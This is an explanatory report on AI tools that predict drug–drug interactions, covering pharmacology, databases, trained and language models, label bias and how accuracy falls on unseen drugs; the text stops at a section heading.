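# AI decision support in drug safety: overreliance, uncertainty reporting and validation before clinical use

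## Drug interactions and the decisions a prediction can inform

A drug–drug interaction happens when one medicine changes the effect or blood level of another. An ordinary dose can then act like an overdose, or a treatment can stop working. Older people are the most exposed because they take the most medicines. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing drug-drug interactions research*, cite an estimate that about half of elderly patients take at least one pair of drugs that could interact, and a study of nursing homes in which 77.3% of residents did. Those figures count potential interactions, most of them of moderate severity, rather than injuries. Still, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists unrecognised and mismanaged interactions among the important causes of illness and death from prescription drugs. Some approved drugs have left the market because of interactions.

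Nobody can test every combination of medicines. A thousand medicines form 499,500 pairs, not counting larger combinations such as the eight medicines one patient might take. Predictions are meant to cover the untested combinations, and what they must get right depends on the kind of interaction.

### Changes in blood level

Clarithromycin, a common antibiotic, blocks CYP3A4, the enzyme that breaks down the cholesterol-lowering drug simvastatin, so simvastatin accumulates. Jacobson (2004), in *Comparative pharmacokinetic interaction profiles of pravastatin, simvastatin, and atorvastatin*, reported that in healthy volunteers clarithromycin raised total exposure to simvastatin 10-fold and exposure to its active form 12-fold. In the same work, exposure to two other statins rose less, with atorvastatin rising more than fourfold and pravastatin almost twofold. A tool that predicted the same interaction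 with clarithromycin for every statin would therefore be wrong about at least one of these three.

Pharmacologists express such results as an exposure ratio (the "AUC ratio" in their literature), which is total blood exposure to a drug taken with a second drug, divided by exposure to it taken alone. If a tablet gives 100 units of exposure alone and 1,000 units with clarithromycin, the ratio is 10. A ratio of 1 means no change. Some medicines instead lower exposure by making the body produce more of the enzyme. If exposure falls from 100 units to 20, the ratio is 0.2.

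FDA's *M12 Drug Interaction Studies* (2024), the US edition of a guideline that regulators and industry wrote together, classifies inhibitors by how much they raise exposure to a sensitive test drug. An inhibitor is strong if it multiplies exposure by 5 or more, moderate from 2 up to 5, and weak from 1.25 up to 2. Companies often treat an interaction as negligible when the 90% confidence interval of the exposure ratio stays between 0.80 and 1.25. FDA accepts that default but considers it too cautious for most drugs, since small changes in exposure seldom matter. They can matter a great deal for a drug whose helpful and harmful doses are close together, so the ratio alone does not measure danger.

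Simvastatin can cause muscle damage, and the severe form, rhabdomyolysis, can injure the kidneys. FDA's *ZOCOR (simvastatin) tablets, for oral use*, the 2023 US label for a simvastatin brand, reports that about 0.03% of trial patients on 20 mg a day developed muscle damage over a median of four years, compared with 0.61% on 80 mg, a rate about twenty times as high. The label therefore rules out clarithromycin for anyone taking simvastatin. If the antibiotic is unavoidable, the patient pauses the statin until the course ends.

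Serious harm is much rarer than a tenfold ratio might suggest. *Statin toxicity from macrolide antibiotic coprescription* (Patel, Shariff and colleagues, 2013) compared older statin users in Ontario who received clarithromycin or a similar enzyme-blocking antibiotic with others who received azithromycin, which does not inhibit CYP3A4. Within 30 days, admissions with rhabdomyolysis were higher by 0.02 percentage points and deaths by 0.25 points, or roughly one extra admission per 5,000 patients and one extra death per 400. The increase in deaths may be so much larger partly because hospital codes pick up rhabdomyolysis poorly, as the team noted, but something besides the statin may also have contributed to the deaths. Most of these patients took atorvastatin, so the figures probably understate the risk with simvastatin.

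In an Austrian study, *A population-based analysis of the risk of drug interaction*, Mesgarpour, Gouya and colleagues (2015) found no excess of deaths or hospital admissions from combining clarithromycin with a statin, after adjustment. In the crude comparison, patients on both drugs died or entered hospital 2.11 times as often as patients on clarithromycin alone, but the statin users were almost twenty years older on average. Adjusting for age, heart disease, diabetes and other antibiotics reduced the ratio to 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.22. The team concluded that the combination does not cause the harm, but the study was too small to establish that. Only 2,317 courses combined the two drugs, and at the Ontario rates that group would contain about six extra deaths and less than one extra case of rhabdomyolysis, among 206 deaths and admissions from every cause. Some doctors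 may also have told patients to pause the statin, which insurance claims would not show.

### Combined effects on the body

Two drugs can also interact without changing each other's blood levels. Anticoagulants slow clotting. Painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen (NSAIDs) stop platelets from clumping and can ulcerate the stomach lining, so a patient who takes both kinds of drug clots less well and may bleed from an ulcer. *Impact of Cytochrome P450 and P-glycoprotein Gene Polymorphisms* (2026) suggests that these effects of NSAIDs explain the extra bleeding among older patients who took them with the anticoagulant rivaroxaban.

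*Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (2025) reports on 51,794 patients in Denmark who had started an anticoagulant after a blood clot. They had 3.5 bleeds per 100 person-years while off NSAIDs and 6.3 while on them, or one extra bleed for every 36 patients treated with an NSAID for a year. After adjustment, the risk on NSAIDs was about double overall, 1.79 times as high with ibuprofen and 4.10 times as high with naproxen. The study was observational, and patients with pain bad enough to need a painkiller may be sicker to begin with, but the mechanism of the interaction makes a causal effect plausible.

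An exposure ratio near 1 would not reveal any of this. The M12 guideline covers blood-level interactions but not combined effects, so a model trained to predict exposure ratios can perform well by that standard and still miss one of the most common dangerous pairs in practice. Some pairs fall into both categories. Huang and colleagues list the anticoagulant warfarin with NSAIDs as interacting through both blood levels and combined effects.

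### The tools

Three kinds of software now check drug pairs for interactions. Interaction databases are curated lists of known interactions with severity grades, which pharmacy and prescribing software uses to warn when a patient's medicines include a listed pair. Interaction models are trained to score pairs, including pairs that no database contains. General and medical chatbots answer typed questions about drug combinations in ordinary prose.

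The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* describes drug interaction checking as a standard function of electronic prescribing and dispensing systems, and AI-based prediction as an emerging addition.

### From the laboratory to the label

The earliest decision a prediction can inform is which laboratory experiments a drug company's scientists run on a new compound. Much of that choice is already settled, because under M12 they check whether the compound blocks any of seven common enzymes and work out which enzymes clear it from the body. A prediction can do more to guide the choice of experiments on less common enzymes, the transport proteins that carry drugs in and out of cells, and the compound's breakdown products. It could also help a team choose between several candidate compounds. In these uses, a false alarm leads to unnecessary lab work or,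 at worst, to the company abandoning a good compound. A miss leaves a pathway unexamined, although later work may still reveal it, because companies normally trace where a dose goes in the human body before the largest trials.

Next the company must decide whether to run a clinical interaction study, in which people take the drug with and without a partner and the researchers measure the ratio directly. Regulators review that choice. For ordinary enzyme blocking, M12 supplies a numerical screen:

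K > 50 × C

Here C is the highest concentration of free drug in the blood at the top recommended dose, and K is the inhibition constant, a laboratory measure that is lower for stronger blockers. If C is 0.1 micromolar, the company can dismiss the risk only if K exceeds 5 micromolar. A drug that fails the screen goes on to more detailed modelling, then to a study in people if the modelling cannot rule out the risk.

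This screen is designed to tolerate false alarms. When a laboratory cannot reliably measure a very small free fraction of drug in the blood, the company assumes it is 1%, a convention that regulators adopted to guard against missed interactions. *Future directions in drug-drug interaction evaluations* (2025), by a working group of drug companies, lists overestimated risk among the main laboratory difficulties with the guideline. A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary study, and in the meantime the company may exclude patients on common medicines from its trials. A missed interaction is worse, because the drug then enters large trials, and perhaps the market, with nobody looking for it.

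One good study can also answer the interaction question for many drug pairs. If a strong inhibitor of CYP3A leaves a new drug's exposure unchanged, FDA generally lets the company assume that weaker inhibitors of the same enzyme will too. Predictions are most useful where this kind of extrapolation fails, as it often does for transport proteins.

The company drafts the label and the regulator approves it. FDA's *Drug Interaction Information in Human Prescription Drug and Biological Product Labeling* (2024), a draft guidance, is meant to help companies decide what interaction information to include and where to put it. A yes-or-no prediction is of little use for writing a label, because the label has to tell doctors what to do. Simvastatin's label, for example, prohibits use with clarithromycin but allows up to 10 mg a day with the heart drug verapamil. Jacobson's figures help explain the difference.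 Verapamil raised simvastatin exposure about fourfold, so if exposure rises in step with dose, 10 mg taken with verapamil acts roughly like 40 mg, the usual maximum, while 10 mg taken with clarithromycin would act like 100 mg.

A drug label that overstates an interaction deprives patients of a useful combination wherever doctors follow it, while a label that omits an interaction leaves every prescriber without instructions for managing it. FDA's reviewers faced a version of this choice with Paxlovid, a COVID-19 treatment that contains ritonavir, a strong CYP3A inhibitor. FDA named interactions as the drug's key safety concern, and its reviewers chose a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, instead of a separate risk-management programme.

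### After approval and at the bedside

Once a drug is in wide use, safety staff at companies and regulators look for signals, meaning patterns in reports or health records that suggest a new or underestimated harm. Mesgarpour and colleagues cite an analysis of raw reports to the FDA that counted 56 cases of rhabdomyolysis in 14.6 million prescriptions of simvastatin with a CYP3A4 inhibitor, against 62 in 103.8 million without one, about a sixfold difference in rate. In their own study, a crude doubling of risk disappeared after adjustment, which shows how easily an interaction can seem to exist when the patients taking both drugs are sicker. A false signal takes up investigators' time and can frighten patients off a safe treatment if investigators act on it, while a missed signal lets the harm continue.

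Some safety signals concern drugs already known to interact. The European Union's drug safety committee, PRAC, reviewed Paxlovid taken with drugs that prevent organ rejection and, as MDedge reported, highlighted serious reactions, some of them fatal. Paxlovid contains ritonavir, which was already known to affect the enzyme that breaks down these anti-rejection drugs. Patients needed closer monitoring of their blood levels, which a better prediction would not have provided.

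In practice, the people who maintain the database and the hospital or pharmacy group that configures the software decide which warnings appear on a prescriber's screen. They make these decisions in advance for thousands of patients, and pharmacists are often in charge of the settings. A needless warning takes a few seconds, but there are many, and each makes the next easier to ignore. A missing warning can also cause harm, because clinicians may assume that no warning means the combination is safe, an assumption The Pharmaceutical Journal advises against.

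The last decision is whether to change the prescription, and the prescriber makes it, often on a pharmacist's advice and ideally with the patient. The harm from a wrong prediction depends mostly on the alternatives. For a patient taking simvastatin, clarithromycin is easy to replace. Pharmacy Times' *Statins and Macrolide Antibiotics* suggests an antibiotic that does not block the enzyme, such as azithromycin, so even a wrong warning would do most patients little harm. An anticoagulant after a clot is rarely optional, so the painkiller is the drug to change. In an editorial quoted in European Society of Cardiology's *Risk of internal bleeding doubles when people on anticoagulants take NSAID painkillers*, the cardiologist Robert Storey recommends the lowest dose for the shortest time when a patient cannot avoid an NSAID. The decision is harder with Paxlovid. Under the boxed warning in FDA's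 *PAXLOVID (nirmatrelvir tablets; ritonavir tablets), co-packaged for oral use*, prescribers must weigh the interaction against the drug's benefit in preventing hospitalisation and death. A patient could die because a false alarm led a doctor to withhold the drug, or because a dangerous interaction was missed.

### How sure a prediction has to be

A little arithmetic shows why these decisions cannot share one cut-off. Let p be the probability that a predicted interaction is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

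p > F / (F + M)

If missing a drug interaction would be 99 times as bad as switching antibiotics needlessly, a 1% chance of a real interaction justifies the switch. If withholding an antiviral from a frail patient would be half as bad as the interaction, the threshold rises to 33%. These ratios are invented, and real ones are hard to agree on. Using such thresholds also requires a calibrated probability, which a model that only ranks drug pairs from more to less suspicious does not provide.

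The harm an error can do also depends on the stage at which it occurs. Experiments, trials and a regulator can catch a wrong score in the laboratory before it affects patients, but a wrong answer given to a prescriber may get no further check. A tool could therefore be good enough to suggest experiments but nowhere near good enough to change a prescription. Its developers might offer it as a source of research leads, as support for a clinician who still decides, as evidence for a regulator, or as a system that makes decisions itself. The evidence needs to support the particular role they propose.

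## How the tools arrive at a prediction

Pharmacy alert systems, interaction models and chatbots may all assess the same two drugs, but they produce their answers in different ways, which affects what can go wrong.

### The curated rule

An interaction database looks up recorded interactions rather than calculating them from the drugs' properties. Editors read trials, case reports and drug labels, and write an entry for each pair of drugs they judge to interact. When someone enters a prescription, the software converts product names to active ingredients and searches the entries for every possible pair, which for eight medicines means 28 pairs. It returns what the editors wrote, usually a severity grade, often a rating of the evidence, and advice such as lowering the dose.

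Many entries in drug interaction databases are predictions. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) compared the British National Formulary (BNF), the French medicines agency's Thesaurus, and Micromedex, a commercial database widely used in the United States. BNF editors rate an interaction "theoretical" when they infer it from laboratory work or from the behaviour of related drugs. Fewer than a third of BNF entries had any evidence rating, and more than half of those were rated theoretical. In Micromedex, controlled studies had clearly established only 8.7% of the interactions.

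Editors also write rules for whole classes of drugs, such as beta blockers. Kontsioti and colleagues warn that drugs in one class can pose very different risks when combined with the same drug, as statins do with clarithromycin.

*Retrospective cohort observation on psychotropic drug-drug interaction and identification utility* (2023) describes how two databases classify drug pairs when the search finds nothing. Lexicomp has a grade for "no known interaction", and Drugs.com has a category for pairs on which it holds no information. Software that displays only warnings shows a blank screen for both, so the prescriber can't tell them apart.

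### The trained model

An interaction model turns each drug into a vector (a list of numbers), combines the two vectors and computes a score. The vectors can be built from several kinds of information. *OpenDDI* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 20 models, used chemical structure written as text (SMILES notation), three-dimensional shape, protein sequences, written descriptions, and the paths that link a drug to enzymes and other biological entities. An early model, DeepDDI, compares a drug's structure with those of every drug in a reference set and compresses the similarity values into the drug's vector.

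Graph-based models use molecular graphs, knowledge graphs or both. In a molecular graph, the points are atoms and the links are chemical bonds. The model repeatedly updates each atom's numbers using its neighbours' numbers, until they reflect the surrounding fragment of the molecule, then combines them into one vector for the drug. In a knowledge graph, the points are drugs, enzymes, transport proteins and targets, and the links are facts, such as that clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4. The model passes information along these links in the same way, so it can connect clarithromycin to simvastatin through CYP3A4, the enzyme they share.

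The final step squeezes the combined numbers into a single value between 0 and 1. If z is the model's raw output for a pair,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In a toy model, z = −3 + 5.2 × s, where s is 1 if one drug blocks an enzyme that clears the other, and 0 otherwise. Clarithromycin and simvastatin give z = 2.2 and a score of 0.90. Ibuprofen and the anticoagulant rivaroxaban give z = −3 and a score of 0.05. That pair can cause serious bleeding, but the score doesn't reflect this because the model has no input for combined effects. A real model uses hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which correspond to anything a pharmacologist would recognise.

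Training sets the weights (here −3 and 5.2). *Rethinking Drug-Drug Interaction Modeling as Generalizable Relation Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which gives the model a penalty for each labelled pair. The penalty is −ln(score) if the label is "interaction" and −ln(1 − score) if the label is "no interaction". A score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 if the label is "interaction" and 2.30 if it is "no interaction". The training program adjusts the weights to make the total penalty over many thousands of pairs as small as possible.

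A developer's list of inputs is weak evidence of how a model reaches its scores, because an input can have little effect on the score. In *ColdDDI*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced one drug in a pair with another drug that had the opposite label, and measured how far the score moved. If a model relies on shared enzymes or targets, the score should move more when the original pair shares one. Only two of nine models showed a large difference. One was EmerGNN, which passes information through the knowledge graph in both directions, and the other was a language model trained further on drug pairs. TIGER and MKG-FENN had the same graph as input but showed almost no difference.

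For about two thirds of the recorded interactions in this study, the graph contained no shared enzyme, transporter or target that could explain the interaction. One example is aspirin and warfarin, whose effects overlap only in that both make bleeding more likely.

### The language model

A language model computes which words are likely to follow a given text. A chatbot user who types two drug names receives prose, usually without a number, so researchers who want a score have to extract one. For open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can inspect, Liang and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no answer and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two words. If "Yes" is nine times as likely as "No", the score is 0.9. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they asked the model to write a confidence score between 0 and 1.

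A prompt can include more than drug names. In *Enhancing Medication Safety with LLMs*, De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis (2025) gave models text describing each drug's structure, the organisms it acts on and the genes it targets. They tested the models with no examples, with ten worked examples (five interacting pairs and five labelled as non-interacting), and after fine-tuning, which means further training on labelled pairs. A fine-tuned language model is in effect an interaction model that takes text as input, and it depends on its training labels as other interaction models do.

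Liang and colleagues also put facts from a knowledge graph into the prompt. Without fine-tuning, eleven open-weight models still performed close to chance on drugs absent from the training data. To see what information a fine-tuned model was using, the team replaced the names of the enzymes and targets with a placeholder. AUROC (the chance that a model ranks a true interaction above a non-interaction) fell by 8 percentage points for blood-level interactions with a shared enzyme or transporter, but hardly changed for those without one. Hiding the drug names lowered AUROC by about 4 points, but only where the drugs had no shared protein. Without a shared protein, the model seems to rely on its associations with the drug names.

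With retrieval, the software searches for relevant documents, adds passages from them to the prompt and asks the model to answer from those passages. De Vito and colleagues used this method in HELIOT, a system that checks for allergies and other adverse reactions rather than interactions. It looks up a medicine's ingredients and warnings in a database built from Italian drug leaflets, and searches the patient's notes for past reactions. The model then sorts the case into an interrupting alert, a quieter notice or no alert. In a test on 1,000 synthetic cases, whose notes are likely to be tidier than real ones, the system would have cut interrupting alerts by half compared with traditional software, partly because notes can record that a patient has already tolerated a drug.

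When retrieved sources conflict, a chatbot's prediction can depend on its instructions. Yaowaluk, Tangpanithandee and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance in Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts for Antidotes*, gave ChatGPT and Gemini the severity grades that Micromedex and WebMD assign to 19 serious interactions. When the grades differed, both chatbots mostly chose the more severe one and gave a pharmacological reason. The prompt had told them to prefer the more severe grade when in doubt, so their agreement is not independent evidence that this grade is correct.

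### Where the labels come from

Most training labels come from databases, most often DrugBank, a drug encyclopedia used mainly in research. Its interaction entries are template sentences, such as a statement that the metabolism of one drug "can be decreased when combined with" another. Liang and colleagues started with 1.43 million interacting pairs from the January 2025 release and kept 565,731 pairs, covering 1,900 drugs, after removing biological products, unapproved drugs, metal-containing compounds and drugs with few entries. Two templates, on reduced metabolism and reduced excretion, account for over a third of those pairs. The sentences give the direction of an effect but no exposure ratio, dose or rate of harm.

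The 1,900 drugs can form 1,804,050 pairs, and DrugBank records an interaction for 31% of them. The same calculation for Micromedex, using the counts from Kontsioti and colleagues, gives about 3%. Removing drugs with few entries raised the DrugBank share somewhat, but most of the gap reflects DrugBank's lower threshold for counting a pair as an interaction. Nobody has run half a million clinical interaction studies, so most of the DrugBank entries must have been inferred by applying known pharmacology to other drugs. A model trained on these entries may largely be relearning the rules used to infer them.

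Jin and colleagues merged twelve databases and used language models to fill in uncertain labels, producing a dataset of 2.5 million interacting pairs. When they deliberately corrupted labels, the accuracy of every model they tested fell sharply and steadily. Filling in labels with a language model adds data but also an unknown number of wrong labels.

TWOSIDES, the other common source, was published by Nicholas Tatonetti and colleagues in 2012 and draws on the FDA's collection of reports of adverse events in patients. Each of its labels links a pair of drugs to a side effect that appears unusually often in reports naming both drugs. A model trained on it might predict that a pair causes nausea or bleeding without explaining why.

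Doctors, patients and companies submit these spontaneous reports when they suspect a reaction. Suppose 1,000 reports name both drugs in a pair and 80 of them mention bleeding, while bleeding appears in 2% of comparable reports. That fourfold excess is a good reason to investigate, but it does not give the rate of bleeding among people who take both drugs, because the reports leave out everyone who took them without trouble. Eighty bleeds would be one in 125 among 10,000 users, but one in 12,500 among a million. Calculating a rate from the rhabdomyolysis reports described earlier, which showed a sixfold difference, would also require prescription counts from outside the report system.

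A count of reports also cannot show that the combination caused the bleeding, since people who take both drugs may be older or sicker. Publicity can prompt more reports, and many reactions go unreported. But reports can reveal harms that nobody predicted from pharmacology, and a detailed report can be persuasive if symptoms stopped when the patient stopped the drug and returned when they restarted it. Huang and colleagues note that spontaneous reporting often misses rare or complex interactions. An absence of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a cluster of reports still needs confirmation by other means.

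### Unstudied pairs labelled as safe

Training also needs examples of drug pairs that do not interact, and databases seldom record those. *Comprehensive evaluation of deep and graph learning on drug-drug interactions prediction* (2023) reports that most methods label pairs with no entry as non-interactions, sampling as many of these as recorded pairs. Liang and colleagues did the same but stated that their unrecorded pairs are "unlabeled rather than verified non-interactions".

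Suppose that 300 of 1,000 possible drug pairs interact. Researchers have recorded 200 of these interactions, and nobody has studied the other 100. The database then has no entry for 800 pairs, and one in eight of those interacts. A developer who randomly samples 200 of the 800 and labels them "safe" will mislabel about 25.

Now take 40 pairs that look identical to the model, each combining an enzyme blocker with a drug that the enzyme clears. All 40 interact, but the database lists only 30. If all 40 enter training, the model gives them a common score p, and the penalty is smallest where

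−30 ln(p) − 10 ln(1 − p)

reaches its minimum, at p = 30/40 = 0.75. Perfect training thus produces a score of 0.75 for pairs that always interact. If the developer instead samples a quarter of the unrecorded pairs, only 2.5 of the 10 enter on average, and the score rises to 30/32.5 = 0.92. The pharmacology is the same in both cases, and only the sampling has changed.

The missing labels distort testing too. Suppose a test set contains the 200 recorded interactions and 200 unrecorded pairs, 25 of which really interact. A model that is right about every pair raises 225 warnings, 25 of which are counted as false alarms. Its measured positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct, is 89% instead of 100%. A model that only reproduces the database misses all 25 new interactions but gets a perfect score. The test therefore penalizes finding interactions that the database lacks,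 which is the main reason to build such a model.

*A Hybrid Computational Intelligence Framework with Metaheuristic Optimization for Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction* (2025) tries to avoid labelling undocumented interactions as negatives. Of its 474,723 candidate pairs, 17.2% had a documented interaction. The method treats the rest as unknown and selects a small set of reliable negatives, for instance pairs with no shared enzymes or targets and few similar side effects. This should reduce mislabelling, but it also makes the negatives easy to classify, because a model is least likely to raise a false alarm on these pairs. Checking only for shared proteins would not be enough, since aspirin and warfarin interact but would pass that check.

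For interactions that change blood levels, better negative examples come from clinical studies in which a strong inhibitor left a new drug's exposure unchanged. These studies cover far too few drug pairs to train a model, but they would make a much fairer test.

### When the databases disagree

A developer also has to choose a reference standard, the source treated as correct when scoring the tool. The choice matters because interaction databases overlap little. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) ran 130 real prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates through Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. The table shows their results alongside Kontsioti and colleagues' comparison of whole databases.

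| Comparison | Interacting pairs found | In one database only | In all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kontsioti and colleagues, all entries | 121,351 | 78.0% | 5.7% |
| Kontsioti and colleagues, drugs that all three cover | 44,719 | 55.8% | 15.6% |
| Shareef and colleagues, prescriptions with an anticoagulant | 1,143 | 69.9% | 9.4% |

Different national drug lists explain some of the gap in the first row, but not in the second. Kontsioti and colleagues suggest that commercial publishers may list too many interactions because they fear legal liability for omissions. The databases agree better on the interactions their editors consider critical, but the Thesaurus still did not list the combination of niacin and statins, which the BNF graded severe and Micromedex major.

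Shareef and colleagues also found that the three databases gave the same severity grade to only 39 of the 107 pairs they all listed. Micromedex graded the combination of the anticoagulant apixaban and the NSAID diclofenac as major, Drugs.com as moderate and Lexicomp as minor. In *Potential drug-drug interaction risks of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in outpatients*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) compared grades for 32 pairs involving common antidepressants and found that five matched. Micromedex gave the higher grade in all 27 mismatches. This consistent difference suggests different grading practices more than different views of the pharmacology, but it would still count against a tool scored on its severity grades.

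If the BNF were a new tool tested against Micromedex as the reference standard, its positive predictive value would be 28%, because Micromedex contains only 14,433 of the BNF's 51,481 pairs. It would find 22% of the interactions in Micromedex, and even among drugs that all three databases cover, it would miss 40% of Micromedex's interactions. This would not mean that 72% of the interactions in the BNF, which British prescribers use every day, are wrong. A model's low score against one database is hard to interpret for the same reason.

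High scores are also hard to interpret. A model trained on DrugBank and tested on other DrugBank pairs scores higher for matching DrugBank's conventions, including its low threshold for listing an interaction. If that model reproduced DrugBank perfectly and a hospital then judged it by Micromedex, it would raise roughly nine warnings for every pair that Micromedex lists, assuming the two databases covered the same drugs. Testing against a second database, as Xu, Wu and colleagues did with DDInter, at least shows how much of the performance remains when different editors have compiled the list. Agreement with several databases is stronger evidence, though they may share sources and mistakes.

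### What a score of 0.9 means

A score of 0.9 usually means that a pair resembles the recorded interactions in the training data much more than it resembles the unrecorded pairs sampled alongside them. Such scores are useful for ranking, so a laboratory that can test only 50 of 5,000 pairs could reasonably start with the highest-scoring ones.

The number is seldom the probability that the two drugs interact. Half of a typical training set consists of interactions, and in most other settings the share is lower. Suppose the labels are correct and 0.9 is an accurate probability in the balanced set, which is a question of calibration. The odds of an interaction there are 9 to 1. To carry them over to a setting where a share b of pairs interact, multiply by b / (1 − b):

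new odds = 9 × b / (1 − b)

If 31% of drug pairs interact, as in the DrugBank set, the odds of an interaction rise to about 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If 3% do, roughly the share in Micromedex, the probability is 22%.

The probability that two drugs interact differs from the probability that a patient will be harmed, even when the model estimates the first correctly. The models described here take two drugs as input, but not the dose, the length of treatment, or the patient's age and kidney function. A model could correctly assign a probability near 1 to an interaction between clarithromycin and a statin, yet few patients in the Ontario study were seriously harmed.

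The score does not measure severity either. DrugBank's sentence about reduced metabolism can describe a drug whose exposure rises by a third or one whose exposure rises tenfold, and a model trained only on whether an entry exists does not learn to score the second higher. Some models instead predict the type of interaction. In Jin and colleagues' version of this task, every type is an interaction, so a score of 0.9 for "reduced metabolism" means that this type is the best fit, assuming the drugs interact.

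Scores and cut-offs from different models are not interchangeable. When Liang and colleagues tested MKG-FENN on pairs of drugs absent from its training data, it classed 99.96% of them as interactions, although half had no recorded interaction. It therefore found every recorded interaction, and a report that gave only that result would make the model look excellent.

These differences can reverse a decision. In the earlier example of a frail patient who needs an antiviral, withholding the drug made sense only if the chance of a real interaction exceeded 33%. A doctor who read the raw score of 0.9 as a probability would withhold it. But if only 3% of such pairs interact, the chance is 22%, and the patient should get the drug.

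## How accurate the predictions are on new drugs and real prescriptions

Models that predict drug interactions often score above 0.95 out of 1 in published tests. But they may classify only half of drug pairs correctly when neither drug was in their training data, and even a tool with excellent test scores can give mostly false warnings in a hospital.

### What the scores measure

Suppose a tool checks 200 drug pairs, 100 of which interact. It flags 90 of the interacting pairs and 5 of the others. Its sensitivity, the share of interacting pairs it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of non-interacting pairs it doesn't flag, is 95%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged pairs that do interact, is 90 out of 95, or about 95%.

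These figures depend on the cut-off, the score above which the tool gives a warning. A lower cut-off catches more interactions but also causes more false alarms. AUROC, the chance that a model scores a true interaction higher than a non-interaction, does not depend on a cut-off. If three interacting drug pairs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two non-interacting pairs score 0.5 and 0.1, the interacting pair scores higher in five of the six possible comparisons, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing them all by ten would not change it.

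Many models also predict the type of interaction, and researchers often grade these with a measure called macro-F1. For one type, F1 combines the positive predictive value P and the sensitivity S:

F1 = 2 × P × S / (P + S)

If 90% of a model's predictions of a type are right but it finds only 10% of the cases of that type, its F1 score for the type is 0.18. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

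### Four kinds of test

Developers test a model on drug pairs that they kept out of training, and the score depends heavily on which pairs they keep out. For example, if the test pair is clarithromycin and simvastatin, an unseen-pair test omits that pair from the training data but includes clarithromycin with other statins and simvastatin with other enzyme blockers. In a test with one unseen drug, simvastatin is absent from the training data, as a newly invented medicine would be. In a test with two unseen drugs, clarithromycin is absent too.

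A drug that is not in the training data may still closely resemble one that is. Simvastatin differs from lovastatin, an older statin, by a single methyl group, so a model could get most of simvastatin's interactions right by copying lovastatin's. Testing on chemically dissimilar drugs prevents this. In *A Description-Derived Drug-Drug Interaction Benchmark Reveals Split-Dependent Molecular Representation Rankings*, Gil-Sorribes, Filella-Merce and Molina (2026) ensured that no test drug shared a ring framework with a training drug, and capped the structural similarity between test and training drugs at 0.70, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

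Most published scores come from tests on drug pairs that were left out of training, though the individual drugs may have been included. In Gil-Sorribes and colleagues' version, 4,169 of the 4,207 test drugs had also appeared in training. This is a fair test for a model that will only score medicines already on the market, but it is poor evidence of how well a model handles new compounds, for which a company's laboratory most needs predictions.

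### How far the scores fall

Gil-Sorribes and colleagues used the same labels in all four tests, so their results are the easiest to compare. They sorted 1.39 million drug pairs from DrugBank into six categories by the wording of the database's descriptions, then trained models to predict the category from the two molecules. The table shows the best model in each test beside ten models that Xu, Wu and colleagues compared on a different set of pairs.

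| Test | Best macro-F1, Gil-Sorribes and colleagues | AUROC of that model | AUROC of ten models, Xu, Wu and colleagues | Accuracy of the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen pair | 0.899 | 0.991 | 0.963–0.993 | 84–97% |
| One unseen drug | 0.635 | 0.887 | 0.861–0.892 | 64–69% |
| Two unseen drugs | 0.432 | 0.758 | 0.753–0.805 | 49–55% |
| Chemically dissimilar drugs | 0.324 | 0.689 | not tested | not tested |

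The accuracy of Gil-Sorribes and colleagues' best model fell from 90.5% on unseen pairs to 34.3% on chemically dissimilar drugs. The largest of the six categories holds 30.4% of all the pairs, so a program that always chose that category might do nearly as well on the dissimilar drugs.

Some of these errors may matter less than the score suggests. DrugBank has separate categories for drug pairs that raise a drug's blood concentration, reduce its excretion or reduce its metabolism, but all three can mean that the drug builds up in the blood. A model can learn which wording DrugBank uses for a drug it saw in training, but not for a new drug. Part of the fall in score may therefore come from not knowing DrugBank's wording, with predictions of the pharmacology less affected.

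The ten models in the other comparison had the narrower task of determining which drug in a pair alters the other's metabolism and whether that metabolism speeds up or slows down. With four possible answers, the best model was right 55% of the time when both drugs were unseen. Xu, Wu and colleagues took the results for nine of the models from earlier papers and added their own model, GenRel-DDI, which was the most accurate on unseen drugs.

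A model's AUROC can stay high even when it predicts interaction types poorly. In *AIM-DDI*, Park and Lee (2026) tested three models on 572 drugs and 65 types of interaction. When one drug in a pair was unseen in training, the DDIMDL model had an AUROC of 0.98 and a macro-F1 of 0.48. When both drugs were unseen, its AUROC was still 0.95, but its macro-F1 fell to 0.14.

The way the researchers calculated AUROC probably explains this. They pooled all 65 types, so each test pair supplied one correct type and 64 wrong ones, and the model's AUROC rose whenever it scored a correct type above a wrong one. Most types are rare and easy to rule out. If ten types accounted for 90% of the pairs, a program that ignored the drugs and ranked the types by how common they are would reach an AUROC of about 0.88.

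Scores on new drugs are still improving. Park and Lee built a module that combines several kinds of information about each drug. Adding it to three models raised macro-F1 for all of them when both drugs were unseen, to between 0.23 and 0.34. The accuracy of one model, MKG-FENN, rose from 57% to 73% on pairs that included an NSAID.

### Whether the best model stays the best

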